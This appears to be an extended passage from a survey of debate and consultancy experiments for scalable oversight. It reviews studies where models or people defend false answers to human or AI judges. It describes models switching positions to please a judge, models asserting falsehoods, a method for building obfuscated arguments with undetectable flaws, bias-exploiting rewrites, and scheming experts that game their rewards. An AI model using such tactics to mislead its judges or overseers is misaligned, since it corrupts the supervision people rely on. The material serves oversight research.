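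Carro and colleagues interpret the Elo gap as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That conclusion is hard to accept because the questions have no established right answers, so the study can't measure judge accuracy, and neither debater is on the false side in the sense that matters for debate. Honesty training may also have less effect on moral questions, because a model can argue for an unpopular moral position without saying anything it knows is untrue, which it usually can't do for a false claim about physics.

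#### Choosing a side to please the judge

Carro and colleagues let a model choose which position to defend before the consultancies and turn-taking debates. They first described a judge whose views they had designed to conflict with the model's beliefs. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution read that its judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often switched to the position such a judge would prefer, but rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. The models were willing to drop a stated belief to win, at least on moral questions.

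The debaters' opening prompts described the character, but the real judge never played it and was prompted to be objective. Writing for the wrong judge may have weakened some of the debaters' arguments, which is another reason not to treat the win rates as a pure measure of how well models argue against their beliefs.

### Current models and false factual claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two AI systems take opposite sides on factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, so one had to defend the inaccurate position. The human judges held either mainstream or sceptical views on these subjects. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10%. Accuracy improved by up to 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% for sceptical judges. AI judges with human-like personas were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for people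 and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

Refusals seem most likely on claims like these, since developers often train models not to spread medical misinformation. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether the debaters refused or argued weakly. Human judges still chose wrongly about 30% of the time, so the inaccurate side probably wasn't giving up in every debate. But some judges may have kept their original views whatever the debaters wrote.

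#### Denying that Concorde flew

The 2026 debates that Carro and colleagues ran between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 provide more direct evidence of effort. Their dataset covers ten scientific and technological developments, with ten pairs of statements about each. Every false statement fits a false general view, which the debater must keep to throughout. One such view is that nobody has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.

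In one debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The copy defending the true statement cited Concorde's commercial service and the American ban on supersonic flights. The copy defending the false one wrote that the government had only funded exploratory research, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The model was clearly willing to assert something false, but this was a poor strategy because many judges will have heard of Concorde. It might have done better to admit that Concorde flew and dispute only what American policy had been, but the rule about keeping to the general view prevented that.

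The verdicts also suggest that models assigned the false side were trying to argue for it. Of 92 judges who read a debate, 41.3% picked the true statement beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. 20.7% switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4.3% switched the other way. In consultancy, where nobody challenged the model, 20.0% switched to the true statement and 22.5% to the false one. A consultant that kept conceding would be unlikely to mislead so many people. Even after a debate, more than 40% of judges chose the false statement, though most of them had probably believed it from the start.

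AI judges responded less consistently. With no beliefs written into their prompts, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, probably because it mostly favoured whichever argument it read first, rather than because of skilled deception. It scored 67.7% when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second.

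Carro and colleagues acknowledge that debates over fixed, assigned statements test average rather than worst-case performance. A debater trained to win might look for false claims and lines of argument that a particular judge is worst at catching.

#### Detective stories with a planned defence

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, controlled the false side's effort more closely. They assigned two models to argue that different suspects were guilty in a detective story with a known solution. The false side accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had suspected most, which is similar to using the best distractor in QuALITY.

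The researchers generated reasons for and against each suspect's guilt in advance. A plan then set out what each speech should argue and which evidence it should use, and the debater chose the wording and style. Both debaters could interpret the facts in their own favour but couldn't invent new ones. A language model checked each debate against criteria adapted from competitive debating, and the researchers regenerated the debate until both sides passed. An open concession would probably have failed this check. The false side's speeches were therefore at least competent, though not necessarily the best arguments available.

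Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias in the reader. Different versions made more use of early information, were longer, contained logical fallacies, or used professional-sounding jargon. The researchers rewrote the true side in some debates and the false side in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

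The result shows that a prompted model's competent arguments can be made more persuasive without changing the facts of the case. It doesn't show that these techniques help liars more than honest debaters, because Liu and colleagues pooled rewrites of both sides. The 8.6 points are probably more than a typical rewrite would gain, because they kept only rewrites that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. Training a debater to win would select for persuasive techniques in a similar way, over many more attempts.

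## Two substitutes for trained debaters: skilled humans and selected arguments

Researchers can study what happens when the false side tries to win, even without training a model to do it. They can ask skilled people to defend the false answers, or they can sample many arguments from a model and keep the most persuasive one. People who have agreed to defend a false answer don't share a language model's tendency to concede, and selection should discard most drafts in which a model reveals that its answer is false.

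### Experienced human debaters

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and had them take turns as debaters and judges. The two debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then replied in turn. Each speech was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. After each round, the judge wrote comments, gave a probability for each answer, and either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to continue.

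The scoring rewarded effort on the false side. If the judge's final probability for a debater's answer was *p*, the debater scored log₂ *p*. Someone defending a false answer who raised the judge's probability from 5% to 25% still lost, but improved their score from about −4.3 to −2. The researchers also kept a separate leaderboard for defending false answers. They showed the judge nothing until both speeches were in, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write. The extra time suggests that these debaters had not given up.

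Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Consultants defending a false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. False answers succeeded much less often in debates, where an opponent could object.

#### The null result with GPT-4

The same researchers ran 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Human judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, so debate seemed to offer no benefit.

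In consultancy, judges were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 defended the correct answer and 87% when it defended the false one. GPT-4 therefore fooled them in only 13% of its false consultancies, compared with 40% for human consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that a badly told lie gives the judge a strong signal, whereas some doubt always remains about an honest consultant. Consultancy accuracy was high because GPT-4 lied poorly, which left little room for debate to improve on it.

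On the false side, a prompted model from 2023 thus fell 27 percentage points short of a person. Reluctance to lie explains only part of this gap, because GPT-4 was a weak debater on both sides. It quoted the story less than half as much as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated how well debaters answered their opponents on a five-point scale, giving people 2.5 and GPT-4 1.6. Michael and colleagues also say they may not have worked hard enough on GPT-4's prompt.

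Accuracy was six points higher with people than with GPT-4 in debate, and six points lower in consultancy. The researchers take this as evidence that skilled experts make debate work better and consultancy work worse. The evidence is thin, because neither difference is statistically significant. The conditions also differed in other ways, because data collection began in February 2023 but the team added consultancies only in June and GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed over those months.

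#### What the mistakes can show

Michael and colleagues read the roughly 24 debates that judges got wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In a third, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides. The researchers think accuracy could rise further, because better honest debaters and more patient judges should prevent many of these errors.

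But the false side won the debates that judges got wrong. Those debates can reveal opportunities the honest debater missed, but a debate that the false side lost and a better liar could have won would be among the other 130 or so. To find one, as Michael and colleagues point out, someone would have to invent a better dishonest strategy and guess whether the judge would have fallen for it and whether the honest debater could have countered it.

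The participants had little chance to discover such strategies by practice, since the 154 false answers come to about eight per person. Competitive debaters know how to argue for a side they don't believe, but eight attempts isn't many for learning which lies work on a particular group of judges. The judges were learning too, since they saw the correct answer after every debate. They usually ruled firmly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to punish lies heavily.

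However, when the judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. Judges were therefore sometimes almost certain that the liar was right. In training, such a verdict would strongly reinforce whatever the liar had done.

### Earlier human arguments that didn't help

Two earlier studies had also used people who stood to gain from persuading the judge, and found no benefit. The first was *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), in which Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to defend assigned answers to QuALITY questions. Each writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters, picked one to three short passages as evidence, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the whole story. Some also saw the selected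 passages, and some saw the passages and the arguments.

The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the selected passages. Adding the arguments brought no clear improvement. The researchers suspected the format partly explained this, because each writer argued independently and nobody pointed out the flaws in the opposing case.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested that idea. Ten professional writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. They earned a larger bonus when a judge picked a false answer they were supporting, because that was harder to achieve. The judges were the better half of a pool of 32 and had up to five minutes for each judgement. With an ordinary incentive to abstain when unsure, judges chose correctly 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8%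 of the time with only the story and selected passages. With a stronger incentive to abstain, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments had a statistically significant effect.

Two people rated a sample of the arguments. They preferred those for correct answers, but every type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10, so weak arguments for false answers are not an obvious explanation for these results.

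Michael and colleagues had changed several things at once. Their judges couldn't open the story, but could question the debaters and ask for more rounds. The research question was also different. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has evidence picked by both sides, whereas Michael and colleagues asked whether two experts are better than one. If most of debate's value comes from the evidence each side finds, two experts could easily be better than one even though their arguments don't help a judge who already has that evidence.

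An experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests the same thing. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates much more accurately when they consisted only of quotations than when the debaters could also write arguments around them. Evidence the judge can trust helps the true side, but written arguments let the false side explain that evidence away. Training might therefore help the false side mainly by improving its written arguments, which would matter most on questions that a quotation can't settle.

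### Arguments with a flaw nobody could locate

The most successful dishonest human debaters worked on physics problems. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges in which the team kept changing the rules to stop the dishonest side from cheating. At first, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team then made each debater state explicit claims and narrowed the debate to one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters responded by making ambiguous claims and deciding what they had meant once they knew which meaning was safer.

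The team used cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. With AI debaters, the system would save a copy of a debater when it made a claim, and the opponent could later ask that copy what the claim meant. People can't be copied, so one option for human debaters was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point. A liar then had to settle on one meaning in advance or risk an inconsistent answer.

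These rules didn't stop obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building one. The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if her false answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer. She then defends both statements in the same way.

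Their example from formal logic shows why this works. Suppose *F* is false, and the dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true. She claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together these imply *F*, and exactly one is false. It's the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. An opponent who knows that *F* is false but knows nothing about *A* can't tell which claim to attack. The debater can then split each claim in two with another 50% statement, and still only one of the resulting four claims is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, so a judge who checked one at random would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

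The judge can't reject all long arguments whose steps nobody has fully checked, because some honest arguments are also long, and a single error could ruin them. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, just as an honest opponent would say about an obfuscated argument. In both cases, almost any step the judge inspects will be correct.

Barnes and Christiano report that they could build obfuscated arguments for all of the physics questions they had been studying, but they don't report how often these arguments won. When a commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, they replied that they hadn't tested this systematically. They add that the tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, because liars had easier options such as ambiguity.

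The QuALITY debates hardly test this strategy, because an honest debater can search the whole story for the passage that refutes a false claim. Despite the 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues found, debate could still fail on questions where the honest side has no such text to search. A prompted model that makes only a weak effort to defend a false answer is also unlikely to build such an elaborate argument, whereas training on wins and losses would reward a model for learning to do so.

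### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive mainly through best-of-N sampling. In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, prompted much like a judge but without access to the story, scored each version against a placeholder in which the opponent only claimed to be right. The scoring model wasn't given the correct answer, so it selected for persuasiveness on both sides.

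| Experts | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted (Michael and colleagues) | People | 80% | 78% |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 76% |

The two studies used different questions, judges and rules, so comparisons within each row are more reliable than those between studies. In the human tests by Khan and colleagues, 21 judges made 953 judgements about 47 questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether or not they could interact with the experts, and interaction didn't improve their accuracy in debates. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, compared with 76% for debate.

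#### The tournament

To see whether persuasion favours the truth, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models. They varied the number of drafts and, for some debaters, had a critic suggest improvements. A full round robin would have been expensive, so they used a Swiss-style tournament, in which each debater meets opponents of similar standing. Each debater played four matches over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

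The researchers then fitted the separate Elo ratings for correct and false answers. Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. On another 400 questions, the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and this held for two other model judges. Persuasive debaters had apparently gained more on the correct side than on the false one, which Khan and colleagues call weak evidence that debate would also favour the truth under optimal play.

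However, the trend across all 20 debaters mixes two kinds of skill. A debater's underlying model was the strongest predictor of its rating, with GPT-4-Turbo ahead of the others. Stronger debaters also used longer quotations that matched the story, while weaker ones invented more quotations. A model that reads a long story better will find more evidence for the correct answer, and may gain less when defending a false one. This could produce the upward trend even if pushing debaters harder to win helped both sides equally.

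Comparisons between versions of the same model avoid that problem, and they showed the same trend. For Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, win rates and judge accuracy rose together as N increased. The improvement levelled off at about 16 drafts, and it was less clear when a different model, GPT-4-Base, picked the arguments while GPT-4-Turbo still judged the debates.

Experiments with human judges provide weaker evidence that selection helps. Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments over five weeks before their main test with human judges. In these and the main test, the judges' accuracy in debates they couldn't interrupt stayed between 86% and 92%, although the first experiment used GPT-4 with no selection and the main test used GPT-4-Turbo with the best of 16 drafts. The questions and prompts changed each time, so these results could hide a modest benefit from selection, but they don't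 suggest a large one. Accuracy was lower with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though both used best-of-N selection.

That first experiment also suggests that the null result with GPT-4 may not be robust. Michael and colleagues had used GPT-4 without selection too, and their judges scored 78% with debate, no better than with consultancy. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, debate beat consultancy every time. Different prompts, judges and questions were apparently enough to give debate a clear advantage.

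All of these debates hid the story from the judge. When Khan and colleagues instead used exam questions and had Claude 2 judge arguments from the more capable GPT-4, Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. They thought the weaker judge's limited ability to weigh arguments might be the reason. If so, selecting better arguments would help such a judge only a little.

#### Why the false consultants gained more

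In consultancy, selection had the opposite effect. As N rose, consultants defending false answers improved more than those defending correct ones, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues attribute this to honesty training, which had left more room for improvement on the false side. Their explanation fits the GPT-4 consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, in which GPT-4 was much weaker than a person at defending false answers.

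A second explanation is a ceiling on how much the correct side could gain. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael notes that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Let *c* be how often the judge believes a consultant defending the correct answer, and *f* how often it believes one defending the false answer. Accuracy is then

(*c* + 1 − *f*)/2.

If accuracy is 54% and the average of *c* and *f* is 90%, then *c* is 94% and *f* is 86%. The correct side can gain only six points, while the false side can gain 14. A consultant that always persuaded the judge would raise both to 100% and lower accuracy to 50%, regardless of how training had affected its honesty. So a more persuasive consultant must eventually make such a judge less accurate. Arnesen and colleagues later trained a calibrated judge, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, before training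 any debaters.

Both sides of a debate can't reach that ceiling at once, because one debater's win is the other's loss. The growing truth advantage in the tournament is therefore more informative than the decline in consultancy. If honesty training had left the false side with more to gain, one might have expected the truth advantage to shrink in debate too. It may have grown because the honest opponent also improved and could expose the better lies, or because selection never produced lies good enough to test that opponent.

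The scoring model's ratings of the 16 drafts varied more for false answers than for correct ones, which suggests that the false side had plenty to gain from selection. Khan and colleagues think that the false side produced a variety of poor arguments and that best-of-N discarded the least persuasive. If so, selection made up for unreliable effort, but the best draft could still be far less persuasive than the best possible argument for the false answer.

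### What selection can't find

Best-of-N can only choose among arguments that the model already writes. If the model uses some strategy in a share *p* of its drafts, the chance that at least one of N drafts contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^N,

which is never more than N × *p*. Suppose a model uses a highly deceptive strategy in one draft out of 1,000. With 16 drafts, the strategy is available only about 1.6% of the time, even if it would beat the judge whenever it appeared. If the model never uses the strategy, no number of drafts will produce it.

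Best-of-N works well when a model only sometimes argues badly for false answers, but poorly when it always does. For example, if a model concedes in 30% of its drafts, the chance that it concedes in all 16 is less than one in 100 million.

Training can go further because its effects compound. Suppose each stage of training multiplies the odds that a draft uses a successful strategy by 16. A strategy that began at one in a million would appear in about half of all drafts after five stages. Training, too, can reward a strategy only after the model happens to produce it, but as the model changes, arguments it almost never wrote before can become common, and it can try variations on them.

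The placeholder opponent that Khan and colleagues used also limited the selection, because the scoring model rated each argument as if the opponent had said nothing of substance. It couldn't give a higher score to an opening that looked ordinary but would help the debater two rounds later, such as one of the ambiguous claims that dishonest debaters used in the physics experiments. A debater trained on the final verdict could learn to plan ahead like this.

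These limits affect the correct side too. In two thirds of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct debater had chosen poor evidence, often overlooking a quotation that would have settled the question. If none of the 16 drafts contains that quotation, selection can't add it, and a scoring model without access to the story can't detect that it is missing. Khan and colleagues' caution that debate might not suit deceptive models therefore still applies after selection. But their results don't show which side would improve more if training removed the limits on both.

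### Selecting the critic's arguments as well

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), a team at Arcadia Alignment selected arguments by taking the opponent's replies into account. They used proposer-critic debate, in which one model writes a solution and another attacks it before the judge. The proposer is not assigned a false answer, but the prompt forbids the critic to concede. When the solution is correct, the critic therefore has to argue against it, like a debater assigned the false side.

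Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, with its private reasoning switched off to save money. For each question, it wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In a longer version, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique, bringing the total to about 52,500 model calls and about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether each solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the proposer's score.

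They then worked backwards through the possible debates. For each solution, they estimated the score it would get if the critic picked the most damaging of *m* critiques. Next, they estimated which solution the proposer would choose if it picked the best of *n* by those scores. They could vary *m* and *n* separately without generating anything new. If a solution ranks *r*th from the bottom in a pool of 50, for example, best-of-*n* picks it with probability

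(*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*.

With *n* = 10, the highest-scoring solution gets picked about 18% of the time. The researchers measured proposer accuracy, meaning how often the chosen solution was correct, because a developer would want training to improve it.

The main tests covered 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong. They were programming contest problems, visual grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1), and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. With no critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the proposer won more often while its accuracy fell, so selection was favoring solutions that fooled the judge. Adding a critic stopped this, even with no selection among its critiques. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles,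 but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

Selecting the best of ten critiques made almost no further difference in any of the three areas, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough. Taken at face value, this would support using prompted debaters in experiments, because it would mean that a stronger opponent changes little.

Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive. Stronger selection relies on fewer of the samples, so the estimates become noisier as the expected effect grows. Some questions may also have been too easy for a better critic to help, since accuracy was already near its ceiling on two of the three sets.

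A stronger critic can expose more wrong solutions but also discredit more correct ones. These effects could cancel out, leaving average accuracy the same even if the critic had become considerably more persuasive. The same thing happens in ordinary debate when training improves both sides equally.

A follow-up comment on the post separated two benefits of more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique helped very little, except on the programming problems when there was also a rebuttal. Much of the value of a larger pool may therefore come from reducing noise in the judge's verdict, which doesn't require a critic that tries harder to win.

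Selecting critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the better critiques included a numerical counterexample. It hurt on another problem because even the strongest critic couldn't find a counterexample that worked.

In one problem, the task was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a tree with several equal arms. The proposer gave an incorrect formula, which yields 6 for two arms that are each one step long. A weak critique also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula worked in this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique put the correct value at 4, and the judge's probability fell to zero.

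The correct value is 5. The first step reaches the end of one arm, and each two-step trip after that has a 50% chance of reaching the end of the other, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. The strong critique was correct that the formula was wrong, but its counterexample contained a mistake that the judge missed. Best-of-N starts afresh on each question, so a success like this doesn't make similar arguments more likely later. A critic in training could learn that a confident counterexample wins even when the arithmetic is wrong, and use the same tactic against correct solutions.

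## Experiments in which models choose the answer they defend

The 2018 proposal let debaters choose what to argue for, so that none of them had to lie. Experimenters can do the same to avoid most half-hearted lying, since a model that picks a wrong answer itself usually believes it. However, a model with bad intentions could pick a false answer on purpose.

### The case for open consultancy

In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argues that letting even such a model choose its answer can work, as long as the developer trains it to be convincing. In open consultancy, an expert model picks one of two answers and writes a justification. A weaker judge whom the developer trusts reads the justification and estimates the probability that the answer is right, which becomes the expert's reward. For a new question, the developer accepts whichever answer the trained expert picks. Assigned consultancy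 uses the same reward, but a coin flip decides which answer the expert defends, and the judge gives the final answer.

Let *c* be how likely the judge thinks the correct answer is after reading the expert's best case for it, and *f* how likely it thinks the false answer is after reading the best case for that. An expert that knows both numbers and wants the reward will pick the correct answer when

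*c* > *f*,

whatever it would prefer the developer to believe. Assigned consultancy needs the same condition to beat chance, but gets much less out of it. The model judge in the study by Khan and colleagues, for example, was only 54% accurate with consultancy, although it believed consultants somewhat more often when they defended the correct answer. If *c* were even slightly larger than *f* on every question, an expert that chose its side for the reward would be right every time.

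If *f* is larger than *c*, training pushes even an honest expert towards the false answer. If they are equal, both answers earn the same reward, so a scheming expert can choose the false one every time, while assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that nobody should consult an AI on such a question, because a coin flip would do as well. To follow this advice, the developer would first have to recognise such questions.

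Roger also uses a toy model of a noisy judge to argue that open consultancy can beat debate. Measure convincingness on a scale where zero is neutral. On each question, *c* comes from a normal distribution with mean ε and standard deviation σ, and *f* from one with mean −ε and the same standard deviation. The noise σ is much larger than ε, the two draws are independent, and the expert can't predict either. A judge who hears both sides picks the more convincing one. Since *c* − *f* has mean 2ε and standard deviation √2σ, the correct side wins with probability

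Φ(√2 ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, that is 56%. In open consultancy, the expert has to choose before it knows how the noise will fall. It expects ε from the correct answer and −ε from the false one, so it always picks the correct answer.

A debate verdict depends on one noisy judgement, while training averages over thousands. The advantage disappears if the expert can predict the judge's quirks, because it would then pick whichever answer this judge will find more convincing, and would also be right 56% of the time. The toy model assumes that hearing the two arguments side by side changes neither of them, which leaves out the main reason for holding a debate.

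Choosing also lets an expert work out the answer before committing to it. If a question depends on a long calculation, a debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation openly, since half of the time the result would help its opponent.

Roger acknowledges that open consultancy fails if the expert can argue for both answers equally well. It can also fail through exploration hacking, or if a few bad answers can cause a catastrophe before training corrects the behaviour. Debate has the same weaknesses. If the judge is trained, it may learn how often the expert picks the right side and come to trust it completely, which would give the expert the maximum reward whatever it wrote. Roger's remedy is to train the judge on assigned consultancy, so that it ignores the fact that the expert chose its side.

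### Why researchers assign answers at random

Julian Michael, who helped develop the assigned format, replied to Roger that this argument applies to debate as well as consultancy. In real debate training, the reward for winning would also teach the model to pick the answer most likely to win, then debate it against the next most likely one, so the fair comparison for open consultancy is open debate. Roger agreed and admitted not having considered debate as a reward signal in this way.

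Even then, a debater has to defend the second answer. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers on the study by Kenton and colleagues, described a similar procedure in off-the-cuff remarks that Zach Stein-Perlman posted. The model produces two outputs, and two AIs debate which is better, with one assigned to each. Letting the model choose its answer therefore doesn't remove assigned sides from this kind of training. Unlike in a prompted experiment, though, the reward gives the debater on the worse side a reason to try.

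Michael also explained why his own experiments assigned answers at random. As in the OpenTrust example, a judge can score 90% just by believing a model that is usually right, so a protocol that does supervise the model can add at most ten points. Differences between protocols are easier to see when the model defends the right answer only half the time. Michael never meant assigned consultancy as a practical way to get answers. He added that supervisors might in practice concentrate on cases where a model is likely to be wrong, which would bring the odds of it being right back towards 50/50.

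*Confirmation bias* notes that random assignment also penalises judges who simply defer to the model. Experiments with random assignment give equal weight to cases where the model is right and where it is wrong, but they can't show how judges behave when they know the model is usually right.

*Confirmation bias* tested this with 192 participants, who each answered four questions with the help of a language model. Two questions were about law, one was about medicine, and one was about the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if they had copied its answers. The half who first read the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, and the other half scored 69%. The overall difference was not statistically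 significant, but the arguments did help when the model's own answer was wrong. The model had not been trained to persuade people, and *Confirmation bias* acknowledges that a trained consultant would be a harder baseline to beat.

#### Whether convincingness depends on the protocol

Akbir Khan objected to an earlier step in Roger's argument, the assumption that *c* and *f* are fixed whatever the protocol. Khan gave the example of whether the square root of 3 is rational. A skilled consultant could write a plausible proof that it is irrational, which is true, or that it is rational. In consultancy, the judge sees only one of these proofs and could become almost certain of either answer, so nothing guarantees that *c* is larger than *f*. In a debate, the judge's probabilities for the two answers must add up to 1, so accepting one proof means rejecting the other, and each debater can point out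 faulty steps in the other's proof.

Khan thinks open consultancy suits AI control, where the model may be scheming and people can do only a limited amount of checking. It suits scalable oversight less well, because the judge there lacks the expertise to tell a good argument from a bad one. Roger conceded that debate would probably work better than open consultancy for very capable AIs, but thought that only experiments could show when and on which tasks debate's advantage starts to matter.

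### Assigned and open versions on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues compared assigned and open protocols in July 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, only the debaters see the text, as in the QuALITY experiments. Five are closed tasks, in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. They cover school maths, formal logic, general exam questions, graduate-level science and common misconceptions. The ninth task has college-level questions with images. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued every side. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only the last could judge questions with images.

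Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout, but a judge answering alone is a more demanding baseline. When there was a hidden text, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, though all of them did better when they could read the text than with debate. On the closed tasks, GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate (*p* = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone. These results support the researchers' view that assigned consultancy is a weak baseline.

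Kenton and colleagues built the open versions of consultancy and debate from arguments they had already generated. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which its assigned answer matched its direct answer. For open debate, they reused the existing debates and called the debater with the matching answer the protagonist. The model's direct answers were right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the questions with images.

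In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they caught many more of the protagonist's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Open consultancy led to more accurate verdicts on the tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either protocol, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

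A judge can catch more errors without becoming more accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong on 16% of the closed questions, so a judge who caught half of those errors would gain eight percentage points of accuracy over one who always deferred to the model. The judge would lose that gain if they also rejected about one in ten of the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think noticing errors probably matters most for training, because a judge who misses them rewards the model for repeating them.

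Open debate still requires one debater to argue against its beliefs. When the protagonist is right, its opponent has to defend a false answer that the model has already rejected, and a half-hearted defense makes the judge seem more accurate than it is. When the protagonist is wrong, the opponent has to defend the correct answer while believing it false, and a half-hearted defense gives the judge less help in spotting the mistake. The results might therefore understate how well open debate could expose sincere mistakes.

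#### The question of untrained consultants

When Kenton and colleagues first published their results, Roger noticed that the weaker judges would have scored higher by trusting the open consultant than they did by judging its arguments. Kenton and colleagues then found a bug in their code, which had used the weak judge's own answers, instead of the consultant's, to decide which consultancies counted as open. Fixing the bug raised the weak judges' accuracy roughly to that of the consultant.

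Roger's other criticism still applied. The consultants weren't trained to persuade and argued for what they believed, so the experiment couldn't show whether arguing for the truth would earn the most reward. Roger suggested training a consultant to be as convincing as possible while letting it choose its side, to see whether it learned to defend answers it thought were wrong because they were easier to argue for. A tougher version would add a small reward for bad answers, to test whether training strongly favoured honesty or the model had stayed honest by chance.

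#### Stronger debaters

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters help the judge. The five debaters were four models, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that submitted the best of four drafts. The debates lasted one round, with assigned sides. All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. On tasks with a hidden text, this advantage was slightly larger for stronger debaters, and their debates led to somewhat more accurate verdicts. On closed tasks, the advantage showed no clear trend and accuracy changed little. The steeper rise that Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY may therefore not extend to many other tasks.

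Picking the best of four drafts raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but didn't significantly change judge accuracy, which is consistent with selection helping both sides about equally. Kenton and colleagues call this "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. They also acknowledge that honesty training may have made the models worse at arguing for false answers throughout the study, and suggest repeating it with helpful-only models.

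Better arguments can't help a judge who can't follow them. Kenton and colleagues read 12 formal logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case.

### A critic that is free to agree

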